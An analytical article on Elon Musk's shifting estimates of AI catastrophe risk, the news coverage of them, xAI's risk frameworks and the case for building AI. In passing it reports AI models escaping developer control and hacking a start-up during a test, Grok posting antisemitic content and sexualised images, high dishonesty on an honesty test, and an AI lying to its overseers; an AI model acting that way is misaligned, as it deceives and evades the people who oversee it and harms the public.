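It had little effect on Cruz either. He replied that the United States was in a race with China and that, if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." Creepy Catalog attributes the line to Musk, but Metacast's transcript gives it to a speaker who is plainly Cruz, and The Singju Post gives it to an interviewer. Robots that annihilated humanity would kill Americans no matter who built them, so Cruz's preference makes sense only for a war between countries in which one side has better robots.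 Within a few sentences, they had stopped discussing annihilation. Musk said that America would probably lead for the next few years, and that after this the winner would be whoever controlled the factories that make AI chips, almost all of them in Taiwan. Neither host asked him what would lower the 20 percent figure.

### Musk and Cruz repeat the figure

At X Takeover 2025, an event for Tesla owners, Musk said that Neuralink's implants could greatly increase human intelligence and that people, machine intelligence and robots would be "interwoven" in the future. He then said, according to PolitiQuote's machine transcript, "I think I said I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". The words "I think I said" make it fairly clear that he was recalling an earlier figure rather than making a new estimate.

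Musk's odds of a good outcome, "80%, maybe 90%", are the complement of "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", with the numbers in the same order. But for the bad outcome, a "situation like Terminator", he mentioned only 10 percent, so anyone who heard just that part heard half the risk he had given Rogan's audience in February. He added "seriously" and "that would be bad", presumably in case the film reference had sounded like a joke. He also said that people had to be cautious, as he had told Sunak in 2023, and again did not say whether the good odds depended on that caution. He gave no time frame, and the next question was about life in a society that no longer needs human effort.

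Cruz brought up his podcast interview with Musk on the ABC talk show The View on 9 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, had warned that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". When the co-host Alyssa Farah Griffin pressed Cruz on what the Senate would do, he replied that Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10 to 20 percent. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire l'humanité* (2026) both wrongly date the podcast to January 2026, when the estimate was in fact almost eighteen months old by the time of the broadcast. Counting five to ten years from the wrong date moves the danger from 2030–2035 to 2031–2036. In the published accounts of his appearance, Cruz kept the short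 time frame but left out the 80 percent chance of prosperity. He also replaced the killer robots of his own question with AI in general, which made the event sound like Musk's idea. He recalled reacting to the number with "Holy crap". In the transcripts, those words appear in the opening greeting but not in the exchange about robots, where Cruz asked only whether Musk could see a world in which that was possible.

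## 2026: a figure Musk did not repeat, and a new 90 to 10 split

Before Cruz passed the figure on to viewers of The View, Musk had two chances to repeat it and did not. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him at a Tesla factory in Texas, and the magazine published the 90-minute conversation on 23 July 2026. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes it as his first long interview since the stock market listing of SpaceX, which by then included his AI business.

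Minton Beddoes first recalled that about ten years earlier Musk had said that AI systems improving themselves at great speed terrified him most, and that people would at best become their pet Labradors. Musk remarked that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". She said that in 2023 he had asked for a slowdown, and he replied that he had been one of about 500 people who signed the letter. She then brought up the percentage from Cruz's podcast, told him he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view.

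"I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots," Musk answered, according to Cockatoo's machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). "It's not zero." He had come to the "philosophical conclusion" that he should look on the bright side, because he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He sometimes thought that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". When Minton Beddoes suggested that he had decided to hope for the best, he agreed and said, "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point."

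His answer explains why he worries less, but not whether he thinks the danger has shrunk. He also said "not zero" in 2023, before he began giving percentages regularly, and the phrase neither confirms nor replaces his estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

Minton Beddoes asked again, this time directly, whether Musk still thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would mean the end of humanity, which she called "a high P-doom". Musk replied that in the long run we're all dead, and described the heat death of the universe, the prediction in physics that everything will gradually cool until nothing more can happen. If that is how it ends, he said, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

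He didn't answer yes or no, and the argument he gave instead doesn't support his calm. If only the journey matters, then ending it in 2036 would be about the worst thing that could happen, however the universe ends. Minton Beddoes made a shorter version of this objection when she told him that ten years is not very far off. Musk got past a question about the near future with the line about everyone being dead in the long run, which the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote to complain about colleagues who neglected the near future.

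He was willing to give numbers for other claims in the same conversation. He said that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, that it already wrote software better than at least 90 percent of professional engineers, and that civil war in Britain was probably 20 years away.

### Abundance without control

Musk had also left killer robots out of his forecast at the start of the interview. He expected an "age of amazing abundance" by 2036 unless something derailed it, and his example was a global war "or something like that". Taken literally, his view that the world was heading for abundance as long as there was no third world war rules out a 10 or 20 percent chance that machines kill everyone in peacetime. He probably didn't mean it literally, but he made a similar omission in his talk with Cruz, when he argued for a city on Mars without mentioning AI among the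 threats to civilization.

He did expect people to lose control. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he said "I think it is unlikely", and then that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people. The comparison makes clear that he thought humans were unlikely to stay in control. He called it vanity to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He said people could instead try to give it good values and, as he had in 2024, that the most important thing was for it to seek the truth.

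So Musk thinks some kind of takeover will probably happen and still expects the result to be good. His percentages must therefore measure something worse than the loss of control. In May 2023 he described an AI "uber-nanny" that takes charge for everyone's safety as one of the possibilities to worry about. By July 2026 he thought an arrangement much like that was part of the most likely future.

Minton Beddoes had started reading Iain Banks's Culture novels on Musk's recommendation, and she told him that she didn't find their future very appealing because the people in it have so little agency. Musk insisted that they do have some, "in their small way". Two people who disagree about whether such a future is appealing could agree about everything AI will do in the next ten years and still give very different figures for the chance that it goes badly.

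### A rocket with the same odds

Minton Beddoes then asked whether, if the chance was 10 to 20 percent in ten years, Musk would get into one of his own rockets knowing it had the same chance of blowing up and killing him. In Cockatoo's transcript, he replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a ten-minute cut of the interview on the executive transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, gives his reply as "Yes, but you can't do anything about it."

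With the words "let's say," Musk was changing her question by asking her to imagine a passenger who has no choice, while without them he was stating a fact, presumably about AI. In both versions, his "Yes" may mean only that he had followed the question and was about to amend it, not that he would board. A passenger who can't do anything about the flight hasn't chosen to take it, so in the second half of the reply Musk takes back most of what he seems to concede in the first.

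Software produced both transcripts, and each has errors elsewhere. The shorter one seems more accurate about the war that might derail abundance, which it calls a "massive global thermonuclear war", where Cockatoo has a "massive global pandemic" followed by a stray "war". But it is unreliable about who is speaking. It attributes to Minton Beddoes the whole passage about creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which only Musk could have spoken. It also attributes to her the sentence after the rocket reply, in which Musk said that the only thing people can try to do is "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". A reader of that version would think that Musk dismissed the risk and his interviewer proposed reducing it.

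His amended comparison to a passenger fits most people fairly well, since they have no say in how AI is built, but it fits Musk badly. He runs one of the companies building it, and a minute later he described how his own decisions had sped up the technology. The comparison also understates the stakes of his choices, because someone who boards a risky rocket risks only their own life.

### "Maintained" and "did not withdraw"

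*Elon Musk on AI* again attributes the old figure to Musk. The summary above its transcript says he "maintained there is a 10-20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity". The site describes the summary as written from the transcript and checked against it. A table below the summary lists the figure among Musk's numbers and links to 1:53 in the recording, where Minton Beddoes, not Musk, is speaking.

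Several news reports made the same mistake. NDTV wrote that he "maintains" a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) claimed in its headline that he accepted a "20% Chance of AI Annihilation", and described his words "not zero" as "repeating his earlier estimate", though they did not repeat it. It also quoted him as saying "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years", but Cockatoo's transcript has no such sentence from him.

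A column by Fong in the Hong Kong paper The Standard, *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, went further and presented the 10 to 20 percent as a "stark assessment" from the interview. Fong added that Musk had warned of logical glitches and badly specified objectives turning robots into existential hazards, but Cockatoo's transcript contains no such warning. The Russian political news agency АПН came closer to what happened. Its article *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026) reported that the journalist was struck by how high the probability was and that Musk answered that the universe will end some day anyway. But it also gave the 10 to 20 percent as his current forecast.

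Other reporters worded their accounts more carefully. The Hungarian daily Népszava wrote that Musk had earlier estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance and did not withdraw it in the interview. In China, Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026) reported that the host asked whether the probability still stood at 10 to 20 percent and that Musk did not deny the danger. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers who skimmed either page would have been misled. A line in large type in Népszava presents the percentage as part of what the world's richest man says, and the Sina title means "AI has a 20 percent probability of exterminating humanity".

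Some evidence supports saying that Musk "maintained" his estimate. Minton Beddoes put the figure to him twice and he never objected, and "I still think there's risk" suggests that his opinion had not changed much. People who hear their own estimate read back to them usually correct it if they no longer hold it. Musk's silence is weaker evidence, though, because he had let Cruz describe the event as killer robots without correcting him. He also let Minton Beddoes attach a ten-year limit to the estimate, although in 2025 he had said five to ten years.

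In the transcript, Musk neither repeated his earlier figure nor withdrew it, so the most one can say about his estimate as of July 2026 is that it was "above zero".

Musk may well have decided to stop quoting odds of extinction because he thought such warnings would scare people, and because he sold AI models and robots. The Economist observed that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". Musk told Minton Beddoes that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had dug his own grave by calling his company's Mythos model terrifying and then releasing it, because people who have been told to be scared will be scared. Musk may also have had no settled number that day. He said he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a single day, and that he didn't want to sound like Candide, the hero of Voltaire's satire on optimism, because there was "some risk".

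In *А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?*, the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI asked two specialists about the number. Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant at Positive Technologies, called it a subjective probability. He said nobody has data on 100 earlier civilizations that built human-level AI, 17 of which died. The AI researcher Sergei Karelov thought no formal estimate was possible, and took the 10 to 20 percent to reflect surveys of specialists. Musk has named Hinton as his source and has never mentioned a survey, though other people's figures may come from surveys.

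### Slowing down and enjoying the ride

Musk did propose a way to reduce the risk. The week before the interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called for an industry-run body to test AI models for dangers. Musk said he had talked with Hassabis for a few hours before that proposal came out and had recommended something quicker. The leading companies would hold a call every week or two to discuss safety. Before any of them released a model far more capable than existing ones, its competitors would have a week or two to test it through an online connection, without receiving the model itself. If they thought it was dangerous and its developer did nothing, they would tell the government. Fortune summed up his position as wanting the most advanced models reviewed, but not by the government.

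He wanted Chinese companies to take part too, and thought only the American and Chinese governments had the power to act on a warning. He cited Mythos as a precedent, saying that Amazon had noticed its cybersecurity risks and reported them to the White House. He also mentioned the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, which rates films by their suitability for children.

He argued that "the competitors can keep each other honest" because none of them would be shy about pointing out a rival's faults. This is plausible for faults that a rival can find in a week and would gain from reporting. But companies that inspect one another regularly also have reason to be lenient, hoping for the same when their own models are reviewed. A film is also much easier to judge than an AI model, because raters can see everything in it by watching it all the way through.

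Inspecting models shortly before release would also come too late to prevent harm they cause while their developer is testing them. Kahawatungu's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*, a Kenyan site's copy of a BBC News report, notes that The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up. OpenAI had lost control of them during a security test.

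In September 2026 Musk supported a call by Amodei to slow AI development. This can be reconciled with "enjoy the ride" and his doubts about a stop button. A person can oppose stopping something and still favour doing it more slowly. Musk was also talking about what he could do alone when he said in July, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." A company that slows down alone achieves little and falls behind, but that objection would no longer apply if all the leading companies slowed down together.

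It still goes well beyond the week or two of tests he proposed in July. Those tests would delay a release, but the company could keep training its next model in the meantime, so development need not slow at all. When Minton Beddoes told Musk that month that people thought some kind of system had to be in place within six months, he answered that "six months is a long time", because announcements of breakthroughs sometimes came several times a day. He meant that the checks were urgent, but he plainly took the speed of the technology as given.

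OpenAI's disclosure and the events of that summer may have changed his mind, or he may have seen an advantage in the idea. He had told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic was the leader in AI, and a company behind the leader loses less from a general slowdown than the leader. He had also signed the 2023 letter without expecting anyone to pause, which is a reason for caution about how much the endorsement means.

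### Ninety to ten on Chinese television

Musk gave a percentage again on 23 September 2026, in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group. CRI Hindi, the group's Hindi-language service, confirms the date in an article of 26 September.

According to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*, a Russian news report, Musk put the chance of a favourable scenario at about 90 percent and of a negative one at 10. He said even a 10 percent risk could not be ignored and AI needed close watching. He also called on countries to cooperate on safety, because no single state could control the technology alone. This fits his idea in July of including Chinese companies.

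Life.ru paraphrases the split rather than quoting it, so the hedges Musk usually attaches to his figures may have been lost in translation. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Tells Young People to Study Broadly* (2026) quotes other parts of the conversation at length in English, including his wish that everyone could have "their own personal C-3PO and R2-D2", the Star Wars robots, but omits the split. The Chinese text describes the 10 percent as the risk of people being "replaced".

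A "negative scenario" could be almost anything from mass poverty to extinction. "Replaced" sounds narrower but has at least two meanings. If it refers to jobs, 10 percent makes no sense coming from Musk, who had told Minton Beddoes that AI would do any job better than any person. It would have to mean machines replacing people altogether, which is close to the annihilation he gave a 20 percent chance on All-In. Life.ru's headline, in which a personal R2-D2 comes "instead of a machine uprising", also suggests this reading, though an editor probably wrote it.

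Musk had already given the 10 percent figure to Cruz, as the lower of two, and at the Tesla owners' event, as his only figure for the bad outcome. In September he dropped the 20. If he meant this as a revision, he had halved the top of his range after a summer in which OpenAI lost control of its models and he himself came to support a slowdown. Someone adjusting an estimate to those events would more likely have raised it. He might reply that the response to them had made him more hopeful, but nothing in the published accounts of the interview suggests that he made that connection.

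A simpler explanation is that he chose the more optimistic end of a range he had given since 2024. For two years, his choice between 10 and 20 percent had seemed to depend on little more than the occasion. This time he was speaking to a Chinese audience in the week of a state visit, and he praised "the incredible majesty that is China" in the same interview. Tesla also sells cars there.

He handled his robot forecast in a similar way. IBTimes Australia reports that he expected at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years and, if their number roughly doubled each year, 10 billion in 15 years and 100 billion in 20. Doubling every year would turn a billion robots in year 10 into 32 billion in year 15 and about a trillion in year 20. His own figures imply growth of a little under 60 percent a year. The mistake doesn't affect his argument that there will be an enormous number of robots,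 but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between his 10 and 20 percent estimates.

At the end of its report, Life.ru mentions Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend). He had put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is close to Musk's 10 percent, but in the published accounts Musk's negative scenario has no date and need not kill anyone.

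## Building xAI while putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent

When Musk adopted Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate in March 2024, he already owned a company that was building the technology. Nevada had registered X.AI Corp., with Musk as its director, on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter, signed by Musk, that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk launched xAI in July, before the six months would have ended.

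A pause would have done xAI little harm. A new company with no model of its own could have spent the time hiring researchers and buying chips while OpenAI paused. But Musk later said he had not expected anyone to pause, so he can hardly have counted on a head start. The dates show that he was preparing to build AI when he asked others to stop, but not why he asked.

| Date | xAI and SpaceX | Musk's odds of a bad outcome |
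|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nevada registers X.AI Corp.; Musk signs the pause letter | None given |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI | "Not zero", in May and September |
| November 2023 | | 20 percent "bad" |
| March 2024 | | 10 or 20 percent, end of humanity |
| 2024 | xAI raises $6 billion | 20 percent, annihilation |
| October 2024 | Reported talks on a further round | "Could be" 10 to 20 percent, "goes bad" |
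| February 2025 | xAI drafts its first risk framework | 20 percent, annihilation |
| March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X | 20 percent, maybe 10, killer robots |
| July 2025 | Musk demonstrates Grok 4 | 10 percent, "like Terminator" |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | |
| May and June 2026 | SpaceX prepares its share sale | |
| July 2026 | SpaceX is a listed company | "Not zero" |
| September 2026 | | 10 percent, negative scenario |

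The $6 billion round valued xAI at $24 billion. By the time Musk spoke in Riyadh, the company was reportedly discussing a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, dates xAI's purchase of X to 28 March 2025, eleven days after the Cruz interview came out, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. A Verge article reposted on techyes (2026) puts SpaceX's value after the second deal at $1.25 trillion.

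SpaceX published its plan to sell shares on 20 May 2026. It reportedly hoped to raise about $75 billion (Fortune, 2026), and it wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). By then most of its investment was going into AI. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that AI took $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, and that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025. The techyes article says that about 60 percent of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025, "or about $20 billion", went to xAI, but Morningstar gives $20.73 billion as the total for that year, so xAI's share was probably nearer $12 billion.

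Musk's estimate stayed in the same range as xAI grew. It might have fallen if he thought the company was making AI safer, or risen if he thought adding another competitor was increasing the risk. The two effects could have cancelled out, but he more likely never recalculated.

### The case for joining

Musk has never set out a full argument for building something that he thinks might end humanity. His remarks between 2024 and 2026 add up to one, though, with three premises and a conclusion:

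1. Nobody can stop AI. "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," he told the podcaster Katie Miller in December 2025, according to The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025).
2. The odds depend on who builds it and how they train it. He said in July 2026 that he had created OpenAI as "essentially a counterweight to Google", which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI".
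3. An AI that seeks the truth is safer than one that does not. In Riyadh he contrasted "woke" and "nihilistic" models with "maximally truth-seeking" ones, as The Star's *Elon Musk warns Saudis of dangers of 'woke' AI* (2024) reported.
4. So it is better to take part than to watch. Faced with the acceleration of AI, he said in July 2026, "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club".

The first premise, that Musk could not halt the whole industry alone, is probably true, but being unable to stop something is not a reason to add to it. A fisherman who can't prevent overfishing by staying in port still adds to it when he goes out. His catch hardly matters among thousands of boats, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists four companies that had released new models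 within the previous month, including xAI.

Musk's own account of OpenAI also counts against the idea that one person can't affect the pace of AI. In the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, he says that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", but in the examples he gave, AI accelerated because somebody started an AI company. He did say he had declined to take part in AI "for the longest time", and Google kept working on it in those years, so staying out would not have stopped the technology. Staying out might still have delayed it, which would have given people more time to work on its dangers.

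That history is a problem for the second premise too. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit so that one company would not control AI. By July 2026 he was complaining that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had turned it into an $800 billion profit-seeking business. Musk's intentions did not determine how the company behaved ten years later, and xAI could change in the same way. He has more control over SpaceX than he had over OpenAI, because one class of its shares carries ten votes each and SpaceX told investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes. This may protect his intentions, but it also gives one man the kind of power over AI that he worried about in 2017.

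Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who thought Musk's estimate far too low, rejects the second premise. Windows Central reports that he puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999 percent and believes the only way to avoid this is never to build it. On that view, an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever makes it, and a well-meaning developer improves the odds of survival by at most one in a hundred million.

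Whether he is right depends on whether anybody can control or shape such a system. If nobody can, it makes no difference whether xAI or Google builds it. If people can with enough time and care, the builder matters a great deal, and a careless one makes things worse. Musk takes a position in between. He told Minton Beddoes that he could not control an AI vastly smarter than himself, but that people could try to give it good values. His case for xAI therefore rests mostly on building an AI that seeks the truth.

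### Truth-seeking and Grok's record

The idea that a truthful AI would be safer has some merit. People could more easily supervise an AI that reported its plans honestly than one that hid them. An AI with an accurate picture of the world would also make fewer disastrous mistakes. Musk told Joe Rogan in 2023 that he feared an AI might absorb the belief that humans are a blight, so he may expect a truthful one to recognize that this is false.

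But accurate beliefs don't determine what an AI wants. Humans know more about chimpanzees than any other species does, yet they have cut down much of the forest that chimpanzees live in. Musk has compared people under superintelligence to chimpanzees. An AI that is very good at finding out the truth could also lie to the people who run it, and understanding those people better would make its lies more convincing.

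Musk also assumes that xAI can train a model to be truthful, and Grok's record is poor. In 2025 it brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white people are being systematically exterminated. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that on 8 July Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in numerous posts on X. xAI deleted most of the more offensive posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it. On 9 July Musk demonstrated Grok 4, called it "the smartest AI in the world" and repeated his plan to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robots. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

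xAI also measures honesty directly, with a test called MASK. Researchers ask a model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure to lie, and compare the answers. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) set the limit for releasing a model at a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2. The test is designed to provoke lies, so a rate of 40 percent would not mean that Grok lied in 40 percent of ordinary conversations. Still, it is a very loose limit for a company whose founder thinks honesty is the way to make AI safe.

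xAI missed it a week later, when it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This is partly right, since most people won't ask a coding tool about politics. But a coding tool writes and runs programs, and programmers need to know whether its reports of what it did are true.

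Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and sometimes of minors. One group of researchers estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In January xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people.

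The images show that xAI released a product without adequate limits and restricted it after the harm was done. They have little to do with truth-seeking. None of Grok's failures suggests that it was trying to escape or seize anything, and OpenAI's loss of control over its models in July 2026 was much closer to the disasters Musk describes. xAI's record may therefore be no worse than its rivals' on the danger he worries about most. But his argument depends on xAI being better than its rivals, and nothing in Grok's record shows that it is.

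### When building can lower the risk

A person can believe that AI has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity and still have good reason to build it. Whether AI is worth the risk depends on the possible gains and losses, and Musk claims that the positive scenario outweighs the negative. A narrower question is whether one more company raises or lowers the risk, given that others will build AI anyway.

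All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if xAI does not exist. If it does exist, call the chance that it builds the decisive system s, and the risk in that case a. Call the risk if a rival builds it b, which includes any extra danger from companies hurrying to keep up with xAI. The total risk is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose xAI has a 20 percent chance of building the decisive system, and its system would be half as dangerous as the others, so that a is 10 percent. If competition raises the rivals' risk, b, from 20 to 21 percent, the total risk is 2 + 16.8 = 18.8 percent, so joining has reduced it. If competition raises b to 23 percent, the total is 2 + 18.4 = 20.4 percent, and everyone would have been safer without xAI. The two effects balance when b is 22.5 percent.

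The result depends heavily on xAI's chance of leading. If that chance is 5 percent instead of 20, joining does net harm once competition adds more than about half a percentage point to the rivals' risk. If xAI's system is no safer than the others, any risk added by competition raises the total. Musk said in July 2026 that Anthropic was the leader, which suggests he would not put xAI's chance very high.

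A company could reduce the risk without leading, by making its rivals more careful. Suppose xAI has a 5 percent chance of leading and builds systems as dangerous as anyone else's, but its presence cuts its rivals' risk from 20 percent to 19. The total risk then falls to about 19 percent. Musk's proposal that competitors test one another's models might help in this way. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

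To show that xAI lowers the risk, Musk would need evidence that its models do better than its rivals' on the same independent safety tests. He would also need to know whether xAI has led rivals to shorten their testing or release models sooner, which their internal records might show. There is some unfavourable evidence on the first point. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, found in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index that all the major companies lacked robust safety strategies, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their transparency.

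In May 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit whose founders include former OpenAI staff, and several other safety groups wrote to prospective SpaceX investors about xAI. According to AI Directory, the letter cited reporting that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January, and one of the letter's organisers told WIRED that he considered the company's practices weaker than those of other major developers. A news report reproduced by the advocacy group Encode says the signatories also credited xAI with letting the US government test more of its models before release, and wrote that its record "has not, by itself, foreclosed a better future for the company".

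There is less evidence about competition. SpaceX told investors it wants to run AI computers on as many as one million satellites and build a chip factory, Terafab, to supply them. If these plans succeed, they will add to the world's computing power, which Musk said in 2024 was the reason AI was advancing so fast.

Musk has never given separate estimates of the risk with xAI and without it, so the two can't be compared. His 10 to 20 percent is presumably the risk with xAI. He might think the risk would be 15 percent or 30 percent if he had stayed out.

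### What xAI and SpaceX put in writing

xAI has published risk documents since early 2025, and none of the versions below gives a probability of an AI catastrophe. xAI (2025) described the first, dated 10 February, as a draft for future models and promised an update within three months. The update came on 20 August, more than six months later.

In the August framework, xAI divided the dangers into malicious use, where a person uses Grok to cause harm, and loss of control. For malicious use, it limited its models to answering fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in a test set. It focused on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Like Musk in 2023, xAI put no number on "non-trivial".

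The 1 in 20 limit can't be converted into the chance of a disaster. To do that, xAI would have to estimate how many people would ask such questions in order to hurt others, how much Grok's answers would help them, and how often they would succeed. An event with 100 deaths is also tens of millions of times smaller than the one Musk discussed with Cruz. The limits are still useful because outsiders can check whether a model meets them, as they did with Grok Code Fast 1.

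For loss of control, the danger closest to the one Musk describes, xAI used only the honesty limit. It called the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and wrote that a superintelligent system "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". This is strangely mild language from a company whose owner had, five months before, put the chance of killer robots annihilating humanity at 10 to 20 percent. But the framework covers xAI's own models and Musk was speaking of AI in general, so the danger from Grok could be tiny even if he was right.

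xAI (2025) issued another version on 31 December, and xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June 2026. In the latest version the company wrote that it is "difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities" of particular loss-of-control scenarios. Musk had given David Faber much the same reason in 2023 for not naming a percentage. xAI also undertook to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but it published no estimates in the document. The sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer contain the limits of 1 in 2 and 1 in 20. xAI is not unusual here, as other developers also tend to describe the risks they will accept in words such as "severe" instead of numbers.

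The June version defines loss of control as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Three weeks later Musk told Minton Beddoes that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. That outcome closely resembles one of the four main dangers on his own company's list. xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and a model that nobody could direct or shut down seems unlikely to meet that standard. Musk would probably answer that a system with good values does not need to be under control, but the framework contains no such exception.

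SpaceX's warnings to investors concern a different kind of harm. In the risk factors on its AI products, the company wrote that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual imagery. It disclosed investigations in several countries into allegations that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children. It also disclosed an Irish privacy inquiry and a US inquiry into how chatbots act as companions to young people. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) had reported from an earlier draft that SpaceX might lose access to some markets. In the June filing, SpaceX added that this had already happened. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) puts the money set aside for possible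 legal losses at over $500 million.

Those passages contain no odds that AI will annihilate humanity or "go bad". This is weak evidence about what Musk believes, since companies rarely attach probabilities to the risks in a prospectus, and their lawyers write about threats to the business. They also have little legal reason to warn about extinction, because no one would survive to sue. But an AI disaster that most people survived could easily ruin the company, and Musk's percentages sometimes include such disasters. According to Fortune, SpaceX did cite existential threats that could wipe out civilization when it explained why it wants to put people on the moon and Mars.

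### Worry, commerce and habit

The plainest explanation for Musk's behaviour is that he is afraid of AI and builds it anyway because he thinks he can't prevent it. He was warning about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. When Miller asked whether AI kept him up at night, he said it used to, then added that he still had nightmares about it, at one point "many days in a row". "What am I supposed to do about it?" he asked. He also told her that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants. Talking about his nightmares did not help him sell anything, and it fits his later support for a slowdown. It does not show that he believes any particular percentage, because people can have nightmares about very unlikely events.

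Musk also has a great deal of money at stake. His Riyadh audience was full of investors, xAI was reportedly looking for funds, and he warned of dangers in other models that his own was meant to avoid. Such a warning works as an advertisement, since it implies that the technology is enormously powerful and that buyers should get it from him. The stakes had grown by 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI made up 93 percent of the market SpaceX told investors it could address. Someone acting only for commercial reasons might stress the danger while his rivals were far ahead and play it down once he had shares to sell to the public, which is roughly what Musk did.

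But xAI was raising money, merging or preparing for a share sale for much of the time he was giving these figures, so nearly any remark would have fallen close to a deal. A one in five chance of annihilation is also a strange thing to tell customers. A founder who cared only about sales would more likely have talked about jobs or privacy, where he could promise that his product was better.

The percentage may also be mostly a habit of speech, like the 80 to 20 split Musk used for government waste and fraud. Even xAI's risk frameworks don't use it. This explains the number better than it explains the worry, and it is compatible with the other two explanations, since Musk could fear AI, profit from it, and use a round number he has never worked out.

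xAI's conduct is better evidence than his interviews, because precautions cost money and talk doesn't. If Musk believed that the builder's care could noticeably reduce a 20 percent chance of extinction, he would have had reason to spend heavily on safety staff and to delay a model that failed his company's own honesty test. The reported "two or three" people and the release of Grok Code Fast 1 suggest that he did not hold that belief very firmly, or that he put catching up with his rivals first. They don't show that he was pretending to be afraid.

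At the Grok 4 demonstration in July 2025, Musk gave another reason for building AI, unrelated to lowering the risk. He called the speed of AI "a little terrifying" and said it would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the fact that even if it turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." That curiosity would be a reason to build AI even if the risk were much higher than 20 percent.

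## How news outlets presented the figures as risk assessments

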